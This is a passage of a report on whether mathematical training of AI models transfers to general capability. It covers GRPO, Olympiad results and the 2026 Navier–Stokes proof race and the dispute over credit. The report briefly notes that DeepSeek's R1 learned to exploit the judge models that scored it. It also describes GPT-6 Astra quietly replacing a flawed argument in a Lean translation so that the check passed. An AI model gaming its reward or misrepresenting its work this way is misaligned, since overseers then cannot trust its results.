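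The models' outputs fit the explanation better. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to the next word, with zero meaning no difference. On IFEval, the model trained by reinforcement learning had a divergence from the base model of 0.019, compared with 0.283 for the model trained on short solutions. On MATH500, the figures were 0.084 and 0.372.

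In one example, Huan and colleagues asked the models to write a resignation email and to repeat the request first. The model trained by reinforcement learning repeated the request and wrote the email. The model trained on long solutions began to discuss what the user wanted, kept going over the same points for more than 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and never wrote the email. It had learned to deliberate from mathematics and did so on a task where deliberating didn't help.

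The experiment does not fully separate the effect of the training method from the effect of its settings. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, was 50 times as high in the supervised runs as in the reinforcement-learning run. The two rates are not directly comparable because the training signals differ, but smaller adjustments would by themselves keep a model closer to where it started.

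The team has since changed its explanation, and the revised abstract of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes transfer to "on-policy" training, whether the signal comes from reinforcement learning or supervised learning. Training is on-policy when the model learns from text it wrote itself, rather than imitating text from elsewhere, which is off-policy. According to *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, a model that trains on its own attempts learns more directly to avoid its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning is a slow way to get this benefit, because the reward shows that an answer was wrong but not where the mistake was.

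*One-Token Rollout* (2025) supports the revised account. Its method uses ordinary worked examples, but at each word the model generates several candidates and is rewarded for those that match the example. Models trained this way scored higher on tests of mathematics, code and general reasoning than models trained by standard supervised fine-tuning. A developer can therefore get some of the broader benefit without the full cost of reinforcement learning.

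### Long solutions transfer better than short ones

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always damage a model. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared five ways of teaching mathematics to models. They trained some models and took others from public releases, and compared each with a similar model that hadn't had the mathematical training. The table counts the tests outside mathematics on which scores rose.

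| Training | Models | Tests that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training on mathematical text | DeepSeekMath | 6 of 8 |
| | Rho-Math | 4 of 8 |
| Supervised, science and engineering questions | MAmmoTH2 | 4 of 8 |
| Supervised, short mathematical solutions | Two models | 2 of 8 for each |
| Supervised, long mathematical solutions | LIMO | 6 of 6 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | Four models | 13 of 16 |

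The rows use different starting models and partly different tests, so they are not a fair comparison. Still, the contrast between short and long solutions is striking. One of the models trained on short solutions improved from 40.7 to 72.4 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but lost between one and three points on most of the general tests.

LIMO is a 32-billion-parameter assistant that was trained further on only 817 mathematics problems with long, self-checking solutions. After this training, its score rose from 26.4 to 44.5 on ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, and from 69.3 to 77.5 on CRUX, a test of predicting what code will do.

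To test whether length was responsible, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the solutions to the training questions of s1.1, a similar model whose data were mostly mathematical. A model trained on the shorter solutions did worse than the original assistant on five of the six general tests. The questions were the same, so the gain must have come from how the solutions were written.

The 817 problems probably taught LIMO to use abilities it already had, by working for longer and checking its steps, rather than teaching it much new logic. On LogiQA, another logic test, its average answer grew from 414 tokens to 2,303. Better answers from such a model therefore take more computing to produce. But after reinforcement learning on mathematics, another 32-billion-parameter model raised its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 79.8 to 91.4 while its answers became less than half as long.

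These results look inconsistent with the heavy losses that Huan and colleagues found after supervised fine-tuning on long solutions. But LIMO was larger, had already been trained as an assistant, and was fine-tuned on far fewer examples. Huan and colleagues also tested LIMO and found only a slight loss on the non-reasoning tests, with an index of −6.7.

Another difference may be the length of training. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that models trained on long solutions often get worse at other subjects first, then recover and improve if training continues. How well the training transfers also depends on the quality of the data and the ability of the starting model. In the controlled experiment, supervised fine-tuning went through the problems only one and a half times, so it may have stopped before performance on other subjects could recover.

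Measurements also vary between teams. Both teams compared LIMO with the assistant it came from on GPQA-Diamond, a science test. Huan and colleagues found that the score rose from 40.4 to 62.3, while Zhou and colleagues found that it rose from 50.0 to 55.1. Both found that training on mathematics helped with science, but one gain is more than four times the other, so differences of a few points between training methods should carry little weight.

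### Methods of reasoning transfer more than topics

In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) studied what a model transfers from one kind of problem to another, separating the topic of a problem from the method that solves it.

The main experiment used two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging), and two methods. One method is to look for an invariant, something that stays the same at every step. For example, dominoes cannot cover a chessboard that has lost two opposite corners, because every domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners have the same colour. The other, double counting, means counting the same thing in two ways. If every guest at a party reports how many hands they shook, the total must be even, because it includes each handshake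 twice.

Two topics and two methods make four sets of problems, with 500 in each. Suppose the target is probability problems that yield to an invariant. Goudarzi and colleagues trained one copy of a model on combinatorics problems with the same method, and another on probability problems with the other method. They then compared the two copies on the target:

$$\delta = A_{\text{same method}} - A_{\text{same topic}},$$

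where A is the percentage of correct final answers. Each of the four sets took a turn as the target. Over the full rotation, each set also served once as the same-method source and once as the same-topic source, so a set that was simply better written could not by itself produce the average result.

Training on the same method raised scores more than training on the same topic in all 40 comparisons across two experiments. In the first, the average advantage across five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters was 10.8 percentage points. The second, which used number theory, geometry and two other methods, gave an advantage of 14.3 points. For instance, Llama 3 8B solved 0.8 per cent of the combinatorics problems involving invariants before training, 6.4 per cent after training on the same topic, and 25.7 per cent after training on the same method.

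In the main experiment, training Qwen3-4B on the right topic with the wrong method lowered its average score by 6.3 points, while training on the right method raised it by 9.9.

Similar wording in the questions cannot explain the advantage of sharing a method, because questions on the same topic were more alike in wording than questions that shared a method. But Goudarzi and colleagues compared only the questions, not the worked solutions the models learned from. Solutions that share a method probably also share phrases and layout, which may account for some of the advantage. Two other limitations are that an AI model wrote the problems and reference solutions, and that all the training was supervised.

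If the pattern holds outside mathematics, a project's subject is a poor guide to how much it will improve other capabilities. Training on mathematics would help most with tasks that need the same kinds of steps, such as working through cases or checking a result. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this from reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues compared existing models, and also trained models on a single field and tested them on several. They report that the gains were large on tasks similar to the training but inconsistent elsewhere, and could vanish in fields with different patterns of reasoning.

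Training on subjects other than mathematics might also transfer. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues study transfer to mathematics from logic puzzles in which the solver must satisfy a list of constraints. They used no mathematics problems in the fine-tuning or reinforcement learning of their 7-billion-parameter model. Zhou and colleagues tried three collections of code, reasoning and general-knowledge examples in place of mathematics, and none produced broad gains. They trained on these with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which had also failed to produce broad gains with short mathematical solutions, so the result doesn't show that mathematics transfers better than code.

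Developers may be able to predict transfer before they train. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, 2026) describes a score, computed from recognisable features inside a model, that had a correlation above 0.7 with the changes in performance caused by later training. This is accurate enough to help developers choose training data, but it leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and the work has only begun to extend to reinforcement learning.

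### Do scores rise together across models?

The scores that Huan and colleagues published allow a rough check of whether models that do better in mathematics also do better elsewhere. Across their 30 sets of results, AIME 2024 scores have a correlation of 0.83 with LiveCodeBench and 0.80 with GPQA-Diamond, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation with IFEval, which tests following instructions, is −0.08.

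As in the training experiments, performance in mathematics, code and science is closely linked, while skill at following instructions is separate. But the high correlations are weak evidence that training on mathematics improves code and science, because larger models tend to do better at everything that needs reasoning, and developers often train one model on several subjects. The 30 results are also not independent, since many of the models come from the same few Qwen base models, and the official Qwen3-14B appears twice, once in each mode.

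### Larger models

All these experiments used models of at most about 32 billion parameters, far weaker than the systems that produced the autumn proofs. A company could measure transfer in a leading model directly with an ablation, training two copies that differ only in whether their training includes mathematics. No leading company has published such an experiment.

Transfer could be larger in those models, because a stronger model has more latent ability for mathematical training to bring out. Ren and colleagues find that the ability of the starting model matters. But transfer could also be smaller, because companies already train their models directly on code, science and everyday tasks. A leading model may already have learned from this training much of what a small model gained from mathematics alone, such as checking its work.

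The effect may also depend on the kind of mathematics. Huan, Zhou, Goudarzi and their colleagues mostly used problems with a short final answer and solutions in ordinary language, and did not test training on Lean proofs. A model trained mainly to write Lean might transfer less to science questions, because Lean proofs look different from answers to those questions. It might transfer more to software verification, where the work is nearly the same.

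## Do methods move between narrow and general research?

Training a model on mathematics changes only that model, but anyone who learns how the training method works can apply it to other models and subjects.

Methods have moved between narrow and general research in both directions. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed an algorithm for a small mathematics model in 2024 and used it a year later to train a general reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In the other direction, Google DeepMind replaced its specialised systems with a general-purpose model at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By contrast, the methods introduced in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, have mostly stayed in biology.

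### How GRPO works

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. GRPO changes how training determines whether to reinforce an answer. Huan and colleagues used the same algorithm in their controlled experiment.

A correct answer to an easy question is no sign of progress, so the trainer has to compare each reward with what the model would normally get. The standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates this baseline with a second model, usually about as large as the one in training. The second model takes up a lot of memory, and its estimates are hard to get right because it must predict from a half-written answer whether the finished one will be correct. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and uses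 the average reward as the baseline.

One round of training on a question has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of G answers.
2. A program or another model gives each answer i a reward, r_i.
3. The trainer computes each answer's advantage, which is its distance from the group's average reward in units of the group's standard deviation (a measure of how much the rewards vary):

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

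4. An update makes the words of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the words of the others less likely.

Suppose the question is to find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20, which is 210. The model writes four answers and gets one right, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
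| 210 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 190 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 200 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 400 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update pushes the model strongly towards the correct answer and weakly away from each wrong one. If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. GRPO therefore gives the most weight to rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones.

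If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a training recipe that starts with mathematics, filters out such groups.

Two limits stop a single update from changing the model too much. In the version DeepSeek later used for its general model, training maximises the average over many questions of

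$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Here ρ_i is the probability that the updated model would write answer i, divided by the same probability under the model that wrote it. If ε is 0.2, making a correct answer more than 1.2 times as likely in one update doesn't raise the objective any further. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and a reference copy. It penalises the model for drifting from the copy, and β sets the size of the penalty.

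Later users loosened or removed these limits. DeepSeek reduced the penalty weight β from 0.04 for its mathematics model to 0.001 for its general one, and *Reasoning Curriculum* drops the penalty to encourage exploration. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use software tools while solving mathematics problems, also drops it. Both papers still compare answers within a group.

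### From mathematics to general reasoning

These formulas are not specific to mathematics. GRPO needs a question, several answers and a number for each answer. If the model were asked for a program that sorts a list, and one of its four programs passed the tests, the advantages would again be 1.73 and −0.58.

DeepSeek made this kind of substitution when it trained its general reasoning model, R1 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The company used GRPO on five kinds of questions.

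| Subject | Questions | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | A program compares the final answer with the known one |
| Code | 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug fixes | A program runs tests |
| Science | 22,000 | A program checks the chosen option |
| Logic | 15,000 | A program checks the option or number |
| General requests | 66,000 on helpfulness and 12,000 on harmlessness | Models trained to judge answers |

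At least eight of *DeepSeekMath*'s 11 authors were among R1's 18 core contributors, including Junxiao Song, who had proposed GRPO. The algorithm could therefore have moved to the general model even if no one outside the company had taken an interest in it.

GRPO works for any subject, but the reward it relies on may not. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it could not easily check whether they were correct. For general requests, the reward came from other models that judged R1's answers. R1 learned to exploit weaknesses in those models, so DeepSeek used their rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long, and R1 improved little there over DeepSeek's previous model.

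Another team found a faster way to score software repairs. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, describes SWE-RL, which used GRPO, an algorithm from work on mathematics, to train a model to repair software. The team could use GRPO because a simple program quickly scored each proposed repair by comparing it with the known correct one. The model solved 41.0 per cent of a human-checked set of software problems, which the survey calls the best result for a medium-sized model.

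*DeepSeekMath* also describes a general method for collecting training text. Shao and colleagues trained a small classifier on 500,000 web pages about mathematics and 500,000 other pages, then used it to search 40 billion pages for more mathematics. They picked out sites where it had found many suitable pages, added more pages from those sites to the examples, and trained the classifier again. Four rounds produced 35.5 million pages. They note that the same procedure works for other subjects, such as code. Someone collecting text about chemistry would mainly have to change the starting examples.

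### How much did GRPO speed up general AI?

DeepSeek's use of GRPO shows that the method spread, but not that R1 would have arrived much later without it. In its original use, GRPO modestly improved the mathematics model's scores, from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on school word problems and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on the harder MATH test.

R1-Zero, an early version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, improved far more, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024. But it differed from the mathematics model in much more than subject. It had 671 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, and it could write answers of up to 32,768 tokens, later 65,536, instead of 1,024. Its rewards came from exact checks, whereas the mathematics model's came from a trained judge. These changes probably account for most of the difference in improvement.

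DeepSeek also compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, using a smaller model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage was therefore that it needed less memory and tuning. A company with plenty of computing power could have done without GRPO, but one with fewer chips might have had to train a smaller model or wait.

Somebody else would probably have found a similar shortcut soon. The same month *DeepSeekMath* appeared, *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024) proposed comparing each answer with the average of the others in its group, but for training chatbots on human preferences rather than mathematics. GRPO sped up general AI research only by the time it saved over such alternatives. That time may be short, even though the algorithm became popular.

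### Step-by-step prompting and step-level feedback

Step-by-step prompting spread even more easily than GRPO, because it requires no training. In 2022, researchers found that language models solve many more arithmetic problems when the prompt includes worked examples, or just the instruction "Let's think step by step". School word problems showed the method's value clearly, but the early experiments also covered other kinds of reasoning.

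Developers have since built this habit into the models. R1 reasons at length without worked examples in the prompt, and adding them makes its performance worse. DeepSeek advises users to describe only the problem and the form of answer they want.

Step-level feedback has a more mixed record. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), used people's judgements of individual steps in mathematics solutions to train a model that scores steps. Shao and colleagues then combined this kind of scoring with GRPO. In ordinary GRPO, every word in an answer gets the same advantage, so a mistake in the last line counts equally against the good lines before it. In the step-level version, a word's advantage is the sum of the adjusted scores for its own step and all later steps. If three steps have adjusted scores of 0.8, 0.5 and −1.6, their words get advantages of −0.3, −1.1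 and −1.6, so the step with the mistake is penalised most.

DeepSeek did not use step-level feedback when it trained R1 to reason, because it had found that models learn to exploit trained judges during long runs of reinforcement learning, whether the judges score whole answers or single steps, and that retraining the judges takes substantial resources. Step-level feedback, like GRPO, is not specific to mathematics, but it needs a judge that can reliably assess unfinished work. Such judges are presumably even harder to build for essays or business plans, where an early paragraph that seems weak may serve a purpose later.

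### The Mathematical Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

General methods also move into narrow projects. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, the systems Google DeepMind used at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, relied on general methods from the start. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof combined a language model with the algorithm that had mastered chess and Go. To give AlphaProof enough training material, the team adapted Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to translate about a million problems into formal statements. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each statement in the proof assistant Lean and trained on those that Lean accepted. During the contest, it generated variations of the contest problems and kept training on them.

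AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model based on Gemini with a program that uses fixed rules to derive facts about a geometric diagram. The system can add points to the diagram until those rules yield a proof. In the 2024 problem, it added one point that created many pairs of similar triangles.

Together, the two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of the contest, which only five students solved. But people first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems also took up to three days on some problems, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

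A year later, Google DeepMind scored 35 points with a version of Gemini that read the problems in English and finished within the students' time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the team gave this version extra reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions to consult, and general hints about Olympiad problems. The result shows only that a general-purpose model with special preparation could replace the specialised systems.

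OpenAI also scored 35 points in 2025, according to three former medallists it hired to grade the proofs. Alexander Wei, who led the work, wrote that the result came "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but from advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in giving models more computing power while they answer. The full statement appears in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

Wei and his colleagues Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown explained their choice in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Brown and Wei had earlier worked on systems for games, including poker and the board game Diplomacy. Brown said those projects took years, and building another system for a single task did not seem the best use of time when AI was improving so quickly. The team avoided Lean for a related reason. Wei said informal reasoning can handle much more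 of the world than formal language can express.

The core team had only three people, and the final push lasted about two months. General research had made the narrow project easier, because the team relied on models and training software that many others at OpenAI had built. An outside group starting from nothing would have found it much harder to do the same work with so few people in so little time.

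Wei's statement offers little reassurance to people worried about general acceleration, because although the goal was a mathematics contest, the team was developing ways to train models on tasks whose results are hard to check automatically. This difficulty had limited R1 outside mathematics and code. Hsu hoped to use the techniques to improve ChatGPT and OpenAI's agents, and Brown said the next step was to build them into the company's models more broadly. However, OpenAI did not publish the technical details, and it had a commercial reason to call its methods general.

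Google DeepMind reported a similar move from mathematics to programming. Two months after the Olympiad, a version of Gemini earned a gold-medal score at the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, say this "builds directly" on the Olympiad result. Google DeepMind used the same underlying model in both contests, so its general ability, rather than techniques first developed for mathematics, may explain some of the success in programming.

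By 2026 the Olympiad had become too easy to rank the leading systems. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu both announced full marks, a score only seven of the 666 students achieved, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. The organisers graded the companies' answers separately from the students'. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) notes that the companies had not published enough detail for outsiders to compare the models' size, computing power or number of attempts. It is therefore unclear how much special preparation either system had.

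Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to four other systems and reported full marks for all of them. Three came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the fourth came from Axiom Math, a startup that specialises in mathematics. This is weaker evidence than the official results because, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the answers, including those from Anthropic's own system.

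### Is there still a separate mathematics frontier?

No Olympiad result since 2024 shows a specialised prover beating the best general-purpose models. Axiom Math came closest, with full marks in Das's test, but it only tied with the others. General-purpose models also produced the most famous proofs of autumn 2026. Research problems have become a better test than contests, though models are improving quickly on them too. In July 2026 Asharq Al-Awsat cited a study in which every model scored below 10 per cent on 25 unpublished research problems. Less than three months later, OpenAI released its hundreds of research results, although these came from an unreleased model and were on different problems.

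Specialised systems may still be faster or cheaper on a small class of problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem from the 2024 Olympiad 19 seconds after receiving the formal version, and it could solve 83 per cent of the Olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years. For someone who needs thousands of geometry proofs, a system like this could be a better choice than a large model that takes an hour on each one. But it only works on geometry, and somebody has to write the formal version of each problem first.

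Google DeepMind was still developing AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry in 2025. Luong and Lockhart expected the most useful systems to combine fluent language with formally checked reasoning. Brown told Sequoia Capital that narrow AI can be far better than general-purpose AI in certain fields, and that a general model could use a narrow system as mathematicians use Lean. On this view, specialised provers would remain in use as tools for general-purpose models rather than as alternatives to them.

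Much of the work that is still specific to mathematics therefore happens outside the model. Mathematicians still have to find good problems, write formal definitions, extend Lean's library and judge whether a proof is interesting. Companies can use the results of this work to train general-purpose models, so a mathematics team can contribute to general AI capability without training a model itself.

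### Why AlphaFold's methods spread less

AlphaFold is a useful contrast because its designers built facts about proteins into the system. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. Jumper and colleagues described the second version in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021).

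The system compares the protein with related ones from other species. Positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution are probably close together in the folded protein. A component called the Evoformer uses this information to describe how each pair of amino acids is related. It updates the pairs in triangles of three amino acids, because the three distances must be consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. Another component places the amino acids in space, using a calculation that gives the same shape however the protein is turned.

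Biologists have reused these parts widely. Google DeepMind adapted AlphaFold to predict which small changes in a protein are likely to cause disease, and other teams' programs for designing new proteins use its method of positioning amino acids. But developers of large language models have not adopted the triangle updates or the comparison of related proteins. The triangle updates use a rule about distances, which doesn't apply to the words of a sentence because they have no positions in space.

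Other parts of AlphaFold were not specific to proteins, but most of them came from general AI research. The system uses attention, a method for computing how relevant each part of the input is to the others, which researchers had developed for machine translation. It also trained on its own confident predictions, as earlier image-recognition systems had. General AI research gained little from the reuse of these ideas in biology because it already had them.

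The next version borrowed more from general research, replacing some methods designed for proteins with general ones. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024), Abramson and colleagues replaced the Evoformer with a simpler component. They also replaced the part that placed amino acids in space with a diffusion model, which starts from random positions and gradually removes the noise, as image generators do. This made it easier to handle molecules other than proteins, such as DNA and drugs.

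AlphaFold is good evidence that narrow research can greatly benefit science while contributing few methods directly to general AI. But AlphaFold's target, system and new methods were all narrow. A biology team that instead trained a general-purpose language model by reinforcement learning on laboratory results could develop methods that spread as easily as GRPO.

### Which methods are likely to spread

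A method spreads most easily when people can apply it to a new subject without changing it. With GRPO, they need only new questions and a new source of rewards. With AlphaFold, they would have to replace the comparison of protein sequences across species and the modeling of protein geometry, which are most of what made it new.

The new subject must also provide the feedback the method needs. AlphaProof's technique of practising on variations of a hard problem could be useful in programming, where tests can check each attempt. It would be less useful in history, because no program can check a new interpretation of the French Revolution. Better automatic checking would let such methods work in more subjects, so research on checking answers may apply more widely than research on solving mathematics problems.

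Compatibility and cost also affect whether companies adopt a method. Most leading companies already train large language models, so they can try a new way of training one in their existing software. They are more likely to keep it if it saves money, as GRPO does by removing PPO's second model. A method that requires a new kind of model or expensive expert labels has to offer a much larger improvement to be worth adopting.

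Publishing a method affects who benefits from it. DeepSeek published GRPO, so outside teams could use it in their own models. OpenAI kept the details of its 2025 Olympiad method private, which slows its spread to competitors, but OpenAI can still use it across its own products.

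## How do prestige and company interests change the effects?

A narrow result can speed up general AI research even if nobody reuses the model or the method. It may lead a rival to compete, a researcher to change jobs or a government to spend money. These effects are hard to measure, because people rarely explain their decisions fully and might have made the same ones anyway. The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 is an unusually well-documented case, because the company that produced it admitted that a rumour about a competitor had prompted the work.

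### The race to solve Navier–Stokes

The Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must continue to do so, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. Under the official wording, an answer can be a proof that the motion stays smooth (versions A and B) or an example of blow-up in which a smooth outside force may push the fluid (versions C and D).

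Howlett explains in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that most experts ignored the force. Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, saw that it might help them solve the problem. They built a solution from infinitely many layers, each harmless alone, that blows up when the layers are combined. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, by 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but the combined force was not smooth enough to meet the conditions of the prize problem.

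Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof, spent about a year extending this method with help from Anthropic and OpenAI language models. On 15 August 2026 they obtained blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. A week later they had a Lean proof and began rewriting the model's prose to make it readable.

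On 1 September, OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later confirmed the rumour was about Anthropic's models and said "we were curious if ours could do it too". The rumour was wrong, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. But OpenAI set a new internal model to work on every open Millennium problem.

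OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff divided copies of the model into groups of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send one another messages. Staff asked some groups to look for a proof of smoothness and others to look for blow-up. They also set easier problems. On one of these, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find blow-up in the Euler equations with no outside force.

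Because of that success, the team moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The team used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra, the company's best public model, took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version.

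OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, which Willison priced at $15 million using GPT-6 Astra's public rate of $50 per million tokens. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost a customer $6.5 million. OpenAI's own cost could be quite different, because it ran an unreleased model on its own computers. But it probably spent several times the $1 million prize, which it does not intend to claim.

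### The dispute over credit

OpenAI contacted the two mathematicians on 6 September. The mathematicians and the company disagree about what followed, and TNW says it has not verified either account of the private conversations.

According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge. He also says that when he threatened to go public, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI asked him, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck has apologised for that remark but denies trying to remove Alpöge from authorship of Alpöge's own work. He says the two sides were discussing whether Buckmaster might lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of the rewrite. He says he was also unsure how to give the pair access to OpenAI's internal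 model when one of them worked for a competitor.

In both accounts, Alpöge's employer affected the negotiations over credit, although Buckmaster describes the project as a personal collaboration. Bubeck doubts it was independent because, he says, the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models.

The pair published just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI followed about 12 hours later. Buckmaster said the company's plans had forced him to release work he wasn't happy with, and apologised for one paper he called "AI slop".

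A more serious question is whether OpenAI benefited from the pair's unpublished drafts, which they had been putting into Codex. Buckmaster told NPR that there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI knew more than it admitted. The company says neither its staff nor its agents saw the work before publication. It also says it cannot rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely.

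Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, while its Euler proof used an entirely different one. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because both teams could have started from the same published work. The European Mathematical Society (2026) noted that the Navier–Stokes proof follows a strategy closely related to one proposed by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. TNW suggests that the agents' logs and the terms under which the pair used Codex would help settle the matter.

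### What the Lean check covered

Mathematicians accept the theorem mainly because Lean accepted the code. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that there seemed to be a consensus on this, but that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans". The code and the paper contain different arguments.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain how this can happen. When somebody asks a model to translate a proof into Lean, the usual test of success is that Lean accepts the result. A model can pass by repairing or replacing the argument. They demonstrate this with a false proof of a true statement, that

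$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². GPT-6 Astra, asked to write this argument in Lean, used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original argument was sound.

One of the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work concerns an estimate for an operation, written N⁻¹, that reverses a kind of differentiation. Here ‖F‖ with the subscript r stands for the largest size that a function F and its derivatives up to order r can reach. The paper and the code have, respectively,

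$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{m} \leq C_m\|F\|_{m+4} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|N^{-1}F\|_{m} \leq K_m\|F\|_{m+5}.$$

The code's version is weaker because a user must control one more derivative of F to get the same conclusion. The difference comes from how each argument sums the waves that make up F. If F has m + 4 controlled derivatives, a wave of frequency k contributes at most about |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. Taking m derivatives of the result multiplies this by |k|ᵐ, and reversing N can multiply it by another |k|. That leaves |k|⁻³, which is just small enough for the sum over a two-dimensional grid of whole-number frequencies to converge. The Lean proof instead uses a sum with a fourth power, so it needs m + 5 controlled derivatives.

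Bastounis and colleagues also found a bound on the effect of pressure for which the paper and the Lean code differ in both formula and reasoning. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. The Lean code proves the theorem, and OpenAI told Hindustan Times that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. But Lean checked only the code, so a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check it by hand.

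OpenAI could have found the first mismatch with little effort. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the paper's estimate with the code, it identified the extra derivative in less than four minutes. A company can check one paper before announcing it, even if, as they argue, translating mathematical prose faithfully is in the worst case harder than any problem a computer can solve. OpenAI published three days after finding the proof, and the race with Buckmaster and Alpöge probably contributed to the haste.

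The competition has continued. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that researchers announced another AI-assisted result on the three-dimensional equations in late November, and that nobody outside the team had yet checked it.

### A mathematical result as an advertisement for a general model

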